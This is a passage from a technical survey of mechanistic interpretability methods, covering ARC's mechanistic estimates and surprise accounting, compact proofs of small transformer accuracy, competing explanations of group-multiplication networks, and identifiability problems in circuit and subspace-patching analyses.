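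None of this yet explains the models people use. Weight-sparse models are very inefficient to train and run, and Gao and colleagues could not scale them past tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping them interpretable. They have early results on "bridges", which translate between the activations of a sparse model and those of an existing dense one. But bridges have reconstruction errors, which sparse training was meant to avoid.

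### Noise or a missing mechanism

A residual of 10% could be noise around a mechanism that is otherwise understood, or it could be a second mechanism that nobody has found. The percentage is the same in both cases, so researchers need other evidence to tell which it is.

One direct test is to swap the residuals between inputs. In the bracket network, Redwood Research's team used a formula to predict an early head's output from the share of opening brackets. They split the output into the formula's prediction and a residual, then replaced each residual with one from another string. The loss hardly changed (0.53, compared with 0.55 without the split). For this task, the residual seems to carry little that the network uses, so it is reasonable to call it noise.

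When Engels and colleagues restored either the linear or the nonlinear part of an autoencoder's error, the model's loss improved roughly in proportion to the size of that part. So the nonlinear part contributes to the model's performance, even though it is harder to break into features.

Damage alone doesn't prove that a residual contains a mechanism. Gurnee (2024) found that autoencoder errors raised a model's loss more than random changes of the same size, which suggested that the errors were removing something specific. Engels and colleagues report that this effect disappeared in two follow-up studies that used a more realistic comparison, moving each activation in the direction of the difference between two real ones. Models are apparently more sensitive to changes that resemble real activations, whether or not those changes remove a mechanism.

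Superposition makes the distinction less clear. Concepts that share neurons interfere with one another, and a researcher can describe the network as a set of clean features plus interference that needs no explanation. The researchers who developed causal scrubbing accept this as long as the interference is unstructured. If the network has learned to compensate for the interference, the explanation should include that compensation because it is part of how the network works.

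Searching for the worst case is a stronger test than averaging. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* summarises work by Bushnaq and colleagues (2026), who split the weights of a 67-million-parameter language model into 38,912 simple components, only some of which matter on any given input. Their training method requires the model to still work when any combination of the unimportant components is ablated, and it searches for combinations that do harm. After 320 steps of searching, they could still find combinations that drastically changed the output. Some of the components marked as unimportant could therefore affect the output together, which ablating them all at once might never reveal.

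Researchers can also learn from where the residual falls, since noise should be spread fairly evenly, while a missing mechanism will often show up on particular kinds of input. Engels and colleagues found that large and small autoencoders mostly reconstruct the same tokens poorly, so researchers know which tokens to examine. In the bracket network, the first hypothesis gave a loss of 0.25 on unbalanced strings and 1.31 on balanced ones. Adding the check on the first bracket halved the loss on balanced strings, to 0.65, and lowered it to 0.18 on unbalanced ones.

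## Deriving the network's accuracy from the explanation

Researchers measure loss recovered and faithfulness by running the network on examples. Someone who fully understood a network could work out its accuracy from the weights without examples, as an engineer can calculate a bridge's load limit from the drawings. ARC, which published the *AlgZoo* networks, judges an explanation by whether it makes this calculation possible, which is the strictest test that researchers currently use.

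ARC calls a figure deduced in this way a mechanistic estimate. It holds that an explanation of a network optimised for some loss amounts to a mechanistic estimate of that loss. A researcher who hasn't looked at any of the 432-parameter network's weights could estimate its accuracy at 10%, which is the accuracy of picking one of ten positions at random. This would be a mechanistic estimate, but a terrible one, because the network is right 95.3% of the time.

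### Deducing instead of extrapolating

*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* acknowledges that ARC has no clear definition of "mechanistic". ARC's working rule is never to assume that unchecked behaviour resembles checked behaviour. Under this rule, a low loss on 100 random inputs is no reason to expect a low average loss. The rule also applies to a network's parts, so if two neurons are correlated on 100 inputs, a researcher can't assume that they are correlated in general.

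The essay illustrates this with prime factors. A whole number scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the task is to estimate the average score of the numbers up to 2³⁰, about a billion. If you check 1,000 of them and find that 520 score +1 and 480 score −1, sampling puts the average at 40/1,000, or 0.04. A mechanistic estimate might start from the presumption that the two scores balance and that one number's score gives no information about another's. The 1,000 checks then shift the estimated total from 0 to 40, so the estimated average is 40 in a billion, or 0.00000004, which is much closer to the truth.

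The second estimate would be badly wrong if the presumption were false. ARC conjectures that such a failure always has a structural cause that someone could point out and build into the estimate. ARC concedes in the essay that it doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this kind.

### A network with ten weights

The smallest network that ARC has explained to this standard takes two numbers, *x* and then *y*, and outputs the position of the second-largest (the smaller of the two). It has two neurons and ten weights: two for the input, four between the neurons and four for the output. On numbers drawn from a bell curve, it is wrong for about one pair in 13,000.

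ARC first rescales the neurons so that the input weights are +1 and −1, which doesn't change the answers. Call the neurons *U* and *V*. After the first number, *U* is ReLU(*x*) and *V* is ReLU(−*x*), so *U* holds *x* if it is positive, and *V* holds its size if it is negative. After the second number,

new *U* = ReLU(*y* − *pU* + *qV*)
new *V* = ReLU(−*y* + *rU* − *sV*).

If *p*, *q*, *r* and *s* were all 1, the new *U* would be ReLU(*y* − *x*) and the new *V* would be ReLU(*x* − *y*). Only one neuron would be on, and it would show which number is smaller. ARC's hand-built version has these weights and is always right.

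In the trained network, *p* and *s* are between 0 and 1, while *q* and *r* are at least 1, so both neurons can be on at once. Let Δ be the score for the second position minus the score for the first. The output weights give Δ = *vV* − *uU*, where *u* and *v* are positive. There are six cases.

| First number *x* | Second number *y* | Neurons on | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Above *rx* | *U* | *u*(*px* − *y*) |
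| Positive | Between *px* and *rx* | Both | (*up* + *vr*)*x* − (*u* + *v*)*y* |
| Positive | Below *px* | *V* | *v*(*rx* − *y*) |
| Negative | Above *sx* | *U* | *u*(*qx* − *y*) |
| Negative | Between *qx* and *sx* | Both | (*uq* + *vs*)*x* − (*u* + *v*)*y* |
| Negative | Below *qx* | *V* | *v*(*sx* − *y*) |

In the first row, *y* is above *rx* and *r* is at least 1, so *y* is larger than *x*. It is also larger than *px*, so Δ is negative and the network correctly picks the first position. A similar argument shows that the network is always right in the other three rows with a single neuron on.

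Mistakes can only happen in the two rows where both neurons are on. If the coefficients of *x* and *y* were equal in magnitude there, Δ would be a positive multiple of *x* − *y* and would always have the right sign. ARC found that the magnitudes agree to about 1 part in 2,048.

The error rate follows from this by geometry. If each pair is plotted as a point on a plane, the network changes its answer along a line whose slope differs from 1 by about 1/2,048, and it gets the pairs between that line and the line *x* = *y* wrong. At 45 degrees, a change of 1/2,048 in slope turns a line by half that amount, 1/4,096 of a radian. The wrong pairs fill two wedges of this size, one for positive numbers and one for negative, which together cover 1/2,048 of a radian. A pair drawn from bell curves is equally likely to lie in any direction, so the error rate is 1/2,048 divided by the 2π radians in a full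 circle, or about 1 in 13,000. This is very close to what ARC measured by running the network.

### Counting the coincidences that remain

ARC uses surprise accounting to decide whether this amounts to full understanding. The method measures surprise in bits, where one bit is the surprise of correctly calling a coin toss. Without an explanation, each correct answer from this network is as surprising as one correct call, so 1,000 correct answers in a row carry about 1,000 bits. With an explanation, the total is the surprise of the facts the explanation relies on, plus any surprise left in the accuracy once you know those facts.

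| Step in the explanation | Surprise in bits |
|---|---|
| Rescale the neurons | 0 |
| Check the signs of the ten weights, and whether each of the four weights between neurons is larger than 1 in size | 14 |
| Derive the six cases | 0 |
| Check which coefficient is larger in each of the four cases with one neuron on | 4 |
| Find that the coefficients match to 1 part in 2,048 in the other two cases | 22 |
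| The accuracy, given all of the above | About 0 |

The rescaling and the derivation add no bits because they would work for any weights. The 22 bits come from two matches of 11 bits each, since 2,048 is 2¹¹. ARC's total is about 40 bits, but it could arguably be 36 because the ranges of *p*, *q*, *r* and *s* already determine which coefficient is larger in the four single-neuron cases.

ARC compares the total with the amount of optimisation that selected the network. If only one in 2⁴⁰ randomly chosen networks were this accurate, training would have applied 40 bits of optimisation to find it. An explanation whose total is no higher than that leaves no coincidence to explain. ARC thinks 40 bits plausibly matches the optimisation done here, since training probably had to make those two pairs of coefficients nearly equal. But ARC doesn't measure that optimisation separately, so the comparison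 rests partly on judgement. The number of bits also depends on which alternative networks the researcher treats as equally likely at the outset, and there is no obviously correct choice.

### Competing with random samples

ARC now focuses on a standard it considers easier, which compares the squared error of an estimate with the squared error that random sampling achieves with the same amount of computation. The derivation for the 10-parameter network meets this standard comfortably, because it takes only a handful of operations and sampling would need tens of thousands of runs to get as close.

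Running the 432-parameter network on 10,000 random sequences gives its accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points and requires no understanding of the network. Sampling is much harder to beat with an estimate derived from an explanation when the network is larger. An estimate for a single network might also be close by luck, so ARC suggests adding enough noise to the weights to change the accuracy significantly, repeating the estimate on many such variants, and averaging the squared errors.

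ARC's researchers roughly matched sampling on the 32-parameter network by finding approximate symmetries, which let one calculation cover several cases. They considered even this network too deep for a case-by-case check to count as an explanation.

The number of cases can grow exponentially with depth. The 10-parameter network has six cases. The 432-parameter network applies ReLU to 16 neurons at each of ten steps, so it has 160 ReLUs that can each be on or off. Not every combination can occur, but there are still far too many to check, and checking them all wouldn't count as understanding anyway. If each weight takes up 32 bits, the whole network takes up about 14,000 bits, and training can't have put more information than that into the weights. A proof with more than 14,000 one-bit checks would contain more surprise than the network it was meant to explain.

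ARC has had more success with networks that have no structure to discover. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* presents a method for networks with random weights. Instead of running individual inputs, the method passes a description of all the inputs through the network. For example, if a neuron's input follows a standard bell curve, the average output of its ReLU can be calculated without sampling as 1/√(2π), or about 0.40. Neurons in the next layer add up many such outputs, so their inputs approximately follow a bell curve. The method tracks the averages, how the neurons vary together, and further quantities called cumulants that describe how far the distribution is from a bell curve.

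In networks with two hidden layers of 256 neurons each, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 for the same amount of computation. With four hidden layers, the factor was 10 to 100. With eight, the most detailed version did worse than sampling, although the theory predicts it would beat sampling in a wide enough network.

The advantage was greatest for rare events, which are ARC's main reason for doing this work. On a budget equivalent to 5,695 samples, the method estimated probabilities of around 1 in 570,000 with a typical error of under 30%. Sampling on that budget would usually find no cases, and a developer trying to rule out a rare catastrophic failure by sampling faces the same problem.

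ARC conjectures that some mechanistic method can match any sampling method, if it has access to the process that selected the weights. For instance, someone could then work out how often one chess program would beat another by reasoning about the rules and the programs' strategies, without having them play. Trained networks remain an open problem. The researchers expect they will need to separate the weights into a structured part and a random part, and think this will probably require watching the structure form during training.

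Even if this works, the result may be a long list of cumulants that gives the right accuracy but doesn't help people understand what the network is doing. ARC accepts this and describes its approach as ambitious and mechanistic, "but perhaps not as 'interpretability'".

### Guarantees that can't overstate the accuracy

A mechanistic estimate can be too high or too low, whereas a compact proof gives a lower limit on the network's accuracy. A program called a verifier computes this limit from the network's weights, using the explanation to save time. The limit has to hold for every network the verifier could receive, including those the explanation doesn't fit, so a wrong explanation may make the limit uselessly low but never too high.

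A verifier must never overstate the network's accuracy, but it can meet this requirement without using an explanation. It can always return 0%, or it can run the network on every possible input and return the exact accuracy. Researchers therefore judge a verifier by how close its lower bound is to the true accuracy and how much faster it is than checking every input.

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried this on 151 small transformers that take four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each has one attention head and no MLP. The head attends about 3.4 times as strongly to a number as to one that is smaller by 1, and copies what it attends to. There are nearly 17 million possible inputs, few enough to check them all and compare the derived accuracy with the true accuracy.

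| Verifier | What it takes from the explanation | Average guaranteed accuracy | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every input | Nothing | 99.92% | 2⁴⁷ |
| Cubic | The network's division into separate paths | 95.3% | 2²⁵ |
| Best sub-cubic | All of it | 70.2% | 2²¹ |
| The same without one averaging trick | All of it | 34.9% | 2²¹ |

The cubic verifier, whose work grows with the cube of the vocabulary size, checks only inputs that contain at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. Gross and colleagues proved that this is enough. For example, the network must be right on the input 5, 60, 12, 30 if it is right on all the simpler inputs that keep 60 as the largest number and 30 as the last, and fill the remaining places from the same four numbers. The proof takes about four million times less compute than running every input, and the accuracy it guarantees is less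 than five percentage points lower.

The sub-cubic verifiers use even less computation because they consider parts of the network separately, but their guarantees are much weaker. Suppose one part adds 10 to the correct answer's lead on some inputs and 0 on others, and a second part does the opposite. The lead is always 10, but a verifier that takes the worst case for each part separately can only guarantee 0. When researchers know that one part hardly depends on one of its inputs, the averaging trick reduces this loss by moving most of that part's effect into the calculation for the other part. Using this knowledge doubled the guaranteed accuracy with about the same amount of computation.

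A verifier must also assume the worst about anything the explanation leaves out. Gross and colleagues describe a proof as an ablation that replaces the unexplained parts with whatever values do the most harm. This rules out errors that cancel by chance, which can inflate a faithfulness score, but it also means that small errors greatly weaken the guarantee. In their work, the attention pattern depends on several tables of weights multiplied together, and the product is very close to a single simple pattern. When Gross and colleagues simplified each table separately and assumed that the errors combined in the worst way, their limit on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee useless. Yip and colleagues had a similar but milder problem with modular addition.

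Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation for why small errors don't add up. If so, a researcher could understand everything worth understanding in a network and still be unable to prove much about it. They suggest settling for arguments about the typical case, which a mechanistic estimate provides. ARC, which supported their project, describes its own research in *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* as an attempt to combine interpretability with formal verification.

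Among networks given the same kind of proof, the guarantee tended to be better when the simplified pattern was closer to the real one, so the score seems to reflect how faithful an explanation is. However, Gross and colleagues say their proofs led to no qualitatively new insights about the transformers. The method was more informative on a task for which researchers had already published two conflicting explanations.

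### Shuffling cards

The task is to combine permutations, which are ways of rearranging a fixed set of objects. If three cards start in the order ABC, swapping the first two gives BAC, and then swapping the last two gives BCA. Making the same swaps in the opposite order gives ACB and then CAB. Doing one permutation after another, which mathematicians call multiplying them, always gives another permutation, and every permutation can be undone. A collection with these properties is a group. The numbers on a clock face also form a group under modular addition, but the order in which they are added makes no difference.

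Some of the shuffles form a smaller group, called a subgroup. For example, two of the six shuffles of the cards A, B and C leave C in third place: doing nothing and swapping the first two cards. Any combination of these also leaves C in place. If you follow each of them with a swap of the first and third cards, you get CBA and CAB, the two orders that begin with C. A set made in this way is called a coset. The six shuffles fall into three such cosets, according to where C ends up.

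Matrices, which are square tables of numbers, can also describe shuffles. If the three cards sit at the corners of an equilateral triangle, each shuffle is a turn or a flip of the triangle, which a two-by-two matrix can describe. Multiplying the matrices for two shuffles gives the matrix for doing one after the other. A set of matrices that works like this is a representation of the group. A matrix's trace is the sum of the numbers on its diagonal, which here is 2 for doing nothing, −1 for a turn and 0 for a flip.

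### Two accounts of the same networks

In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained networks to multiply the 120 shuffles of five objects. The main network has one layer of 128 ReLU neurons. It receives two shuffles and outputs a score for each possible answer. Chughtai and colleagues proposed that it works in three steps.

1. Look up the matrices for the two input shuffles.
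2. Multiply them, which gives the matrix for the combined shuffle.
3. For each candidate answer, multiply by the matrix that undoes the candidate, and use the trace as the score.

The right candidate exactly undoes the combined shuffle, leaving the identity matrix, which represents no shuffle at all. That matrix has the highest trace, so the right answer gets the highest score. In the three-card example, it would score 2, and every wrong answer would score 0 or −1. This account extends Nanda and colleagues' explanation of modular addition, in which the matrices describe rotations of a circle.

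The evidence was similar too. Two representations accounted for essentially all of the variation in the input weights. One uses matrices with four rows and columns, and the other only records whether a shuffle takes an even or odd number of swaps. The traces explained 84.8% of the variation in the logits, and removing the remaining variation did not change the loss. Chughtai and colleagues could recover the product matrix from the neurons almost perfectly, and when they removed the four-row version of it, the loss rose from 0.0000024 to 7.55. They examined networks of two architectures on seven groups and concluded that all the networks used this algorithm. As with modular addition, they didn't show how ReLU neurons could carry out the multiplication in step 2.

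Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, rebuilt the same set-up for shuffles of five and six objects. They said they had "completely" reverse engineered the networks, and they found a different algorithm. Apart from a record of whether each shuffle takes an even or odd number of swaps, they found no evidence of matrices in the weights or neurons multiplying them.

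They noticed instead that the two numbers a neuron adds, one from each input shuffle, take only a few distinct values, and that each value corresponds to one coset. They use an idealised neuron to show how this could work. The first shuffle moves the card in place 5 to some place *i*, and the second moves the card in some place *j* to place 1.

| Place | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
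| Contribution of the first shuffle, for each *i* | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Contribution of the second shuffle, for each *j* | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |

The sum is zero exactly when *i* equals *j*, meaning the two shuffles together move the card from place 5 to place 1. If the neuron fires, the card hasn't moved to place 1, and the network can raise the score of every answer that puts it somewhere else. ReLU also outputs zero when the sum is negative, so the network needs a second neuron with the signs reversed. Neurons like these for all 25 pairs of places are enough to identify the shuffle.

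More than 99% of the neurons in 228 networks showed some concentration on cosets, most of them to an extreme degree. When Stander and colleagues removed the others, accuracy stayed the same in 126 of the 128 networks trained on five objects. They also argued that the earlier evidence fitted their account. For instance, the logits would follow the traces if the network only counted how many cosets a candidate shares with the right answer. Even on a task this simple, they wrote, it is "incredibly difficult to do interpretability research and be confident about one's conclusions".

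### How the neurons combine

In *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) tried to turn these accounts into verifiers. They concluded that both accounts described single neurons correctly but failed to explain how the neurons work together.

The matrix account left the ReLU step unexplained. The coset account required a neuron's two contributions to cancel on one coset, which many different sets of weights would achieve. Some of those weights would also bring the sum close to zero for many other shuffles, and a network with such weights would perform badly. The coset account also constrained the output weights only loosely and omitted the constants that the networks add to each score.

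Wu and colleagues found that the missing structure is a set of points that the matrices only rearrange, like the three corners of the triangle. They call it a ρ-set, after the usual symbol for a representation. For shuffles of five objects, the smallest such set for the representation the network uses most has five evenly spaced points in four-dimensional space. Each point has a height, measured along a direction that all the neurons share. Each neuron handles one pair of points. It undoes one input shuffle on the first point and applies the other input shuffle to the second, then subtracts the second height from the first and passes on the difference if it is positive.

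When there is a neuron for every pair, the total becomes simple. Undoing both input shuffles from a candidate answer leaves nothing over only if the candidate is right. Otherwise some shuffle remains, and the candidate's score falls in proportion to the total height that this leftover shuffle makes the points climb. Suppose the triangle's corners have heights of 1, 0 and −1.

| Leftover shuffle | Total climb |
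|---|---|
| None (the right answer) | 0 |
| Swap the top and middle corners | 1 |
| Swap the middle and bottom corners | 1 |
| Swap the top and bottom corners | 2 |
| Either turn of the triangle | 2 |

Points at different heights can't change places without at least one of them going up, so only the right answer loses nothing.

This explains both earlier findings. Chughtai and colleagues saw a representation in every neuron because the heights come from the matrices. Stander and colleagues saw constant values on cosets because all the shuffles that send a given point to the same place form a coset.

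The new account also explains why networks learn one representation much more often than another with matrices of the same size, which Chughtai and colleagues had observed but couldn't explain. The smallest set for the more common representation has five points and needs 25 neurons, while the other's has ten points and needs 100. Across all the representations, the smaller this set is, the more often networks learn the representation. Wu and colleagues didn't need this pattern to work out the mechanism, so it is good independent support for their account.

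### What the guarantees exposed

The verifier for this account builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly. In that network the scores depend only on the leftover shuffle, so a single run gives the right answer's margin over the other answers for every input. The verifier then calculates how far the real network's scores could be from the ideal ones, and counts an input as correct only if the margin is larger than that distance.

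Wu and colleagues tested 100 networks trained on shuffles of five objects.

| Verifier | Average guaranteed accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 100% | 2.20 seconds |
| Coset account | 0% | – |
| ρ-set account | 50.4% | 0.75 seconds |
| ρ-set account, only the 55% of networks that fit it | 91.7% | – |

The 50.4% is an average over networks. The guarantee was close to 100% for about half of them and 0% for the rest. Wu and colleagues found that many of the networks at 0% didn't fit the explanation. Either their neurons didn't all measure height along the same direction, or they had no neurons for some pairs of points. Both faults break the sum over pairs that the mechanism depends on.

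The 91.7% figure calls for some caution, because Wu and colleagues learned to recognise the networks that didn't fit their explanation by studying those with poor guarantees. But the faults are visible in the weights, and the networks with inconsistent directions also tended to have higher losses and larger weights, so the distinction doesn't rest only on the poor guarantees. All 100 networks, including those whose mechanism Wu and colleagues still don't understand, had the properties that the two earlier papers described, so checking for those properties would not have revealed that nearly half of the networks were doing something else.

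Stander and colleagues had gone beyond checking for properties by intervening on their networks in ways that should help or harm them if their account was correct, and the results matched. Wu and colleagues repeated the interventions on networks trained to add modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, that group has only trivial subgroups, so the coset account can't apply.

| Intervention | Accuracy on shuffles of five objects | Accuracy on addition modulo 53 |
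|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Exchange the weights for the two inputs | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of one input's contribution | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse both signs | 100% | 99.69% |
| Replace ReLU with the absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |
| Add noise centred on 1 | 88% | 49.8% |
| Add noise centred on −1 | 98% | 83.2% |

Every intervention had a similar effect on both tasks, though the sizes differed, perhaps partly because Wu and colleagues trained their networks for less time. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value also lowered the loss in both. Stander and colleagues had called this a very strange property that the matrix account didn't predict, and counted it as evidence for cosets. Wu and colleagues explain it without cosets, using the fact that ReLU(*z*) equals *z*/2 + |*z*|/2. In the ρ-set mechanism, the *z*/2 terms cancel when the network adds up its neurons, so replacing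 ReLU roughly doubles the activations and makes a network that is already right more confident.

The interventions could have refuted the coset account and didn't, but their results would have been much the same if the account had been false. It is much harder to use a false account to guarantee that the network's accuracy is close to 100% in less time than it takes to run the network on every input.

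A poor guarantee is weaker evidence, because it may result from how the explanation was turned into a proof. Wu and colleagues warn that the 0% doesn't refute Stander and colleagues' coset account, which includes real observations and partly explains the networks' performance. Wu and colleagues wrote the verifier for that account themselves, so they had to choose what to assume about everything it leaves open. Those choices can't be checked by proof, and they say that some of their worst-case assumptions may have been harsher than necessary.

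## Testing whether rival explanations pass the same checks

The coset account of group multiplication passed interventions that could have refuted it, but the results were similar on a task where the account couldn't be true. So an explanation can pass a fair test that its rivals would also pass. To find out whether the evidence supports only one explanation (the question of identifiability), researchers can deliberately look for rivals and run the same checks on them.

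### Two circuits with the same outputs

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a small example. A network takes one input, 0 or 1. Units A and B each copy it, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. To test a circuit, the researcher sets every unit outside it to zero.

| Units kept | Output for input 0 | Output for input 1 | Input 0, A forced to 1 | Input 0, B forced to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
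| Full network | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A only | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A and B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the network runs normally, three circuits match it perfectly. A researcher who prefers the smallest circuit would reject "A and B", the only complete account, and be left with a tie between "A" alone and "B" alone. No preference for simplicity can break the tie, because swapping A and B leaves the network unchanged.

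Forcing units on does distinguish the candidate circuits. When A is forced on and the input is 0, the network outputs 1, but the circuit containing only B still outputs 0. Forcing B on rules out the circuit containing only A in the same way. If some circuit matches the network exactly, adding tests can shrink the set of circuits that pass perfectly but never enlarge it. A researcher who had run only the ordinary test should report that either unit is enough, not that A is the mechanism.

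The interventions to try are obvious here, but in a language model, redundant pathways may operate only in some contexts, and nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish them.

### Every explanation of a small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Maxime Méloux and three colleagues counted the explanations that pass the field's usual tests. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which outputs 1 when two inputs differ. The counting and comparing networks compute the same function. The trained network is small enough for the researchers to search every possible circuit.

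One of their two searches started from circuits. They ran each circuit alone, kept those that made no mistakes, and tried to read every neuron in them as a logic gate such as AND or OR. A reading counted as valid if the neuron's activity separated cleanly into "0" and "1" values that matched the gate's output.

The researchers started from two algorithms for computing XOR and looked for neurons that could hold each algorithm's intermediate results. One algorithm checks that at least one input is on, but not both. The other, which resembles the comparing network, checks whether only the first input is on or only the second is. To test a choice of neurons, they copied in those neurons' activity from a run on another input, made the matching change in the algorithm, and compared the two outputs. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of cases in which the outputs agree.

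| What they searched for | Test | Number that passed perfectly |
|---|---|---|
| Circuits | No mistakes when running alone | 85 |
| Readings of those circuits as logic gates | Every neuron's activity fits its gate | 45,543, or about 536 per circuit |
| Placements of the two algorithms | Interchange intervention accuracy of 100% | 159 |

Both algorithms had perfect placements in the same network, so the interventions identified neither the algorithm nor its location.

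The raw counts overstate the disagreement. For another XOR network, Méloux and colleagues list all 24 readings of one circuit, but many differ only in how a gate would treat a combination of values that no input produces. Counting readings as the same when they give every neuron the same value on every input leaves six, so the test still does not identify a single mechanism.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons each to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started from algorithms. These counts are underestimates, because the researchers skipped circuits that kept most of the network. No network had exactly one valid circuit reading, and fewer than 2% had exactly one placement. The researchers also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in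 its last few layers alone.

Stricter requirements, including choosing the sparsest circuit, removed some candidates but never left only one. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity, but the number stopped falling at about four gates. Adding noise to the training inputs nearly halved the average number of circuits, from 52 to 29, but the remaining circuits had so many more readings that the total number of readings rose from 107,000 to 285,000.

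Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that language models are very different from these networks and might not have the same problem. They argue that anyone who thinks the problem disappears in larger networks should show why. They mainly suggest requiring, as the theory of causal abstraction does, that an explanation account for every state of the network and give a causal justification for whatever it leaves out. They did not test how many candidate explanations this requirement would rule out.

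### Patches that work for the wrong reason

Interventions separated the rivals in the two-unit network, but an intervention can succeed without acting on the mechanism it is supposed to test. The risk is greatest when researchers search for an intervention that works. Many features seem to be spread over several neurons, so researchers often patch activity only along a single direction, meaning a weighted combination of neurons. Distributed alignment search (DAS) trains such a direction until patching along it changes the output as the hypothesis predicts.

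*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) illustrates what can go wrong with the example of a network that copies its input *x* to its output. Its three hidden units hold *x*, 0 and *x*, and the output is 0 times the first, plus 2 times the second, plus the third. Unit 1 is disconnected because its output weight is 0. Unit 2 is dormant, meaning it could change the output but is always 0. Only unit 3 carries *x* to the output.

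Suppose a researcher patches from a run on input 5 into a run on input 1, along the direction that weights units 1 and 2 equally. Before the patch, the three units hold 1, 0 and 1. The two runs differ by 4 in unit 1 and by 0 in unit 2, so the patch adds the average difference, 2, to both. The units now hold 3, 2 and 1, and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as if the input were 5. The patch never changed unit 3, which carries the input. It produced this output by using the difference in unit 1, which is disconnected, to activate unit 2, which was dormant.

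Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small on the Mary and John task. They used DAS to look for the signal that records which of the two names came first. They searched the MLP in layer 8, which Wang and colleagues had found to contribute little to the task, and separately searched the residual stream just after that layer, the running total that each layer reads from and adds to. The percentages below show how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name. Above 100%, the model prefers the wrong name on average.

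| Where they patched | Trained direction | Same direction without its disconnected part | Everything at that location |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP in layer 8 | 46.7% | 13.5% | −8% |
| Residual stream after layer 8 | 140.7% | 127.5% | 123.6% |

In the MLP, most of the effect depended on activity that cannot reach the output, and patching the whole layer slightly strengthened the right answer. In the residual stream, all three patches had similar effects. The direction found there was also close to the one that most affects which name the name movers attend to.

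An MLP has many disconnected directions. This one has 3,072 neurons but writes to only 768 dimensions of the residual stream, so at least three-quarters of the dimensions of its activity have no effect on the output. After replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, the researchers could find a direction that worked even better. They found the same problem when they patched facts in a larger GPT-2 model, for example to make it place the Eiffel Tower in Rome instead of Paris. This may explain why researchers had earlier been able to edit a fact in layers that don't appear to store it.

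### The reply to the illusion argument

Some of the developers of DAS disagreed. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to the word "illusion" and regard these cases as discoveries about how networks represent information. (This is a different Wu from the one who studied group multiplication.)

They argue that the test for an illusion would reject even unit 3 in the copying network, the unit that carries the input to the output. Its direction also has a disconnected part, because an opposite change in unit 2 can cancel a change in unit 3. By their calculation, patching only the connected part moves the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of to 5.

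This result depends on the length of the direction used for patching. Removing the disconnected part shortens the direction, and Wu and colleagues leave it short. Makelov and colleagues describe patching along the whole line containing the connected part, which amounts to restoring the direction's length.

| Direction in the copying network | Full patch | Connected part, left short | Connected part, length restored |
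|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 3, which does the work | 5 | 1.8 | 5 |
| Units 1 and 2, the misleading direction | 5 | 2.6 | 5 |

Neither version of the test separates the good direction from the bad one in the copying network, because the network has a single output and so every connected part lies on the same line. The network clearly illustrates a dormant pathway, but it is weak evidence about whether the test detects one. The comparison in GPT-2 is better evidence, because 768 dimensions of the MLP's activity are connected.

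Wu and colleagues also question the evidence from GPT-2. The MLP patch changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they consider a failure to find anything. Their own studies routinely get much higher figures, in one case around 85%. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components share this signal, so one that shifts the preference by half is important even if it rarely changes the answer alone. The criticism of the facts experiment is stronger, because each direction was trained and tested on the same single pair of facts and may have learned only to return the other prompt's answer.

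The two teams agree on what happens in GPT-2. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, patching changed the answer as intended about 70% of the time in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP. They disagree mostly about what a successful patch means. A patch through a dormant pathway may be good for controlling a model, but it is poor evidence about how the model normally chooses a name, because ordinary inputs don't use that pathway. Makelov and colleagues therefore recommend searching in bottlenecks such as the residual stream, and confirming a direction's role by other means. They can't rule out that the MLP contains two signals that normally cancel, but they find it implausible that this would happen in every MLP between two communicating heads.

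### Matching any network to any algorithm

DAS and the search by Méloux and colleagues both rely on causal abstraction, the theory that an algorithm describes a network if interventions on the algorithm's variables have the same results as matching interventions on the network. Matching the interventions requires a map from the network's activations to the algorithm's variables. Researchers usually choose linear maps, which only take weighted sums of activations, but the theory allows any map.

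Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that, under assumptions they consider reasonable, any network can be matched to any algorithm if there is no restriction on the map from the network's activations to the algorithm's variables. Intuitively, if the activations still contain the input, a complicated enough map can decode it and calculate whatever the algorithm would have stored at that step. A perfect match then shows what the map can compute rather than anything about the network.

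The test becomes meaningful again if researchers assume something about how the network encodes information. If they assume that features lie along straight directions, for example, only linear maps should count, and most algorithms will fail. But the result is then only as reliable as the assumption. If researchers allow more complicated maps because some features aren't linear, Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much extra complexity a better match justifies.

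Requiring the map to be linear isn't enough to prevent misleading results either, since the misleading direction in GPT-2's MLP was linear. Researchers should ask how flexible the map was and whether the same search would also have succeeded on a network that can't do the task.

### Networks and circuits that should fail

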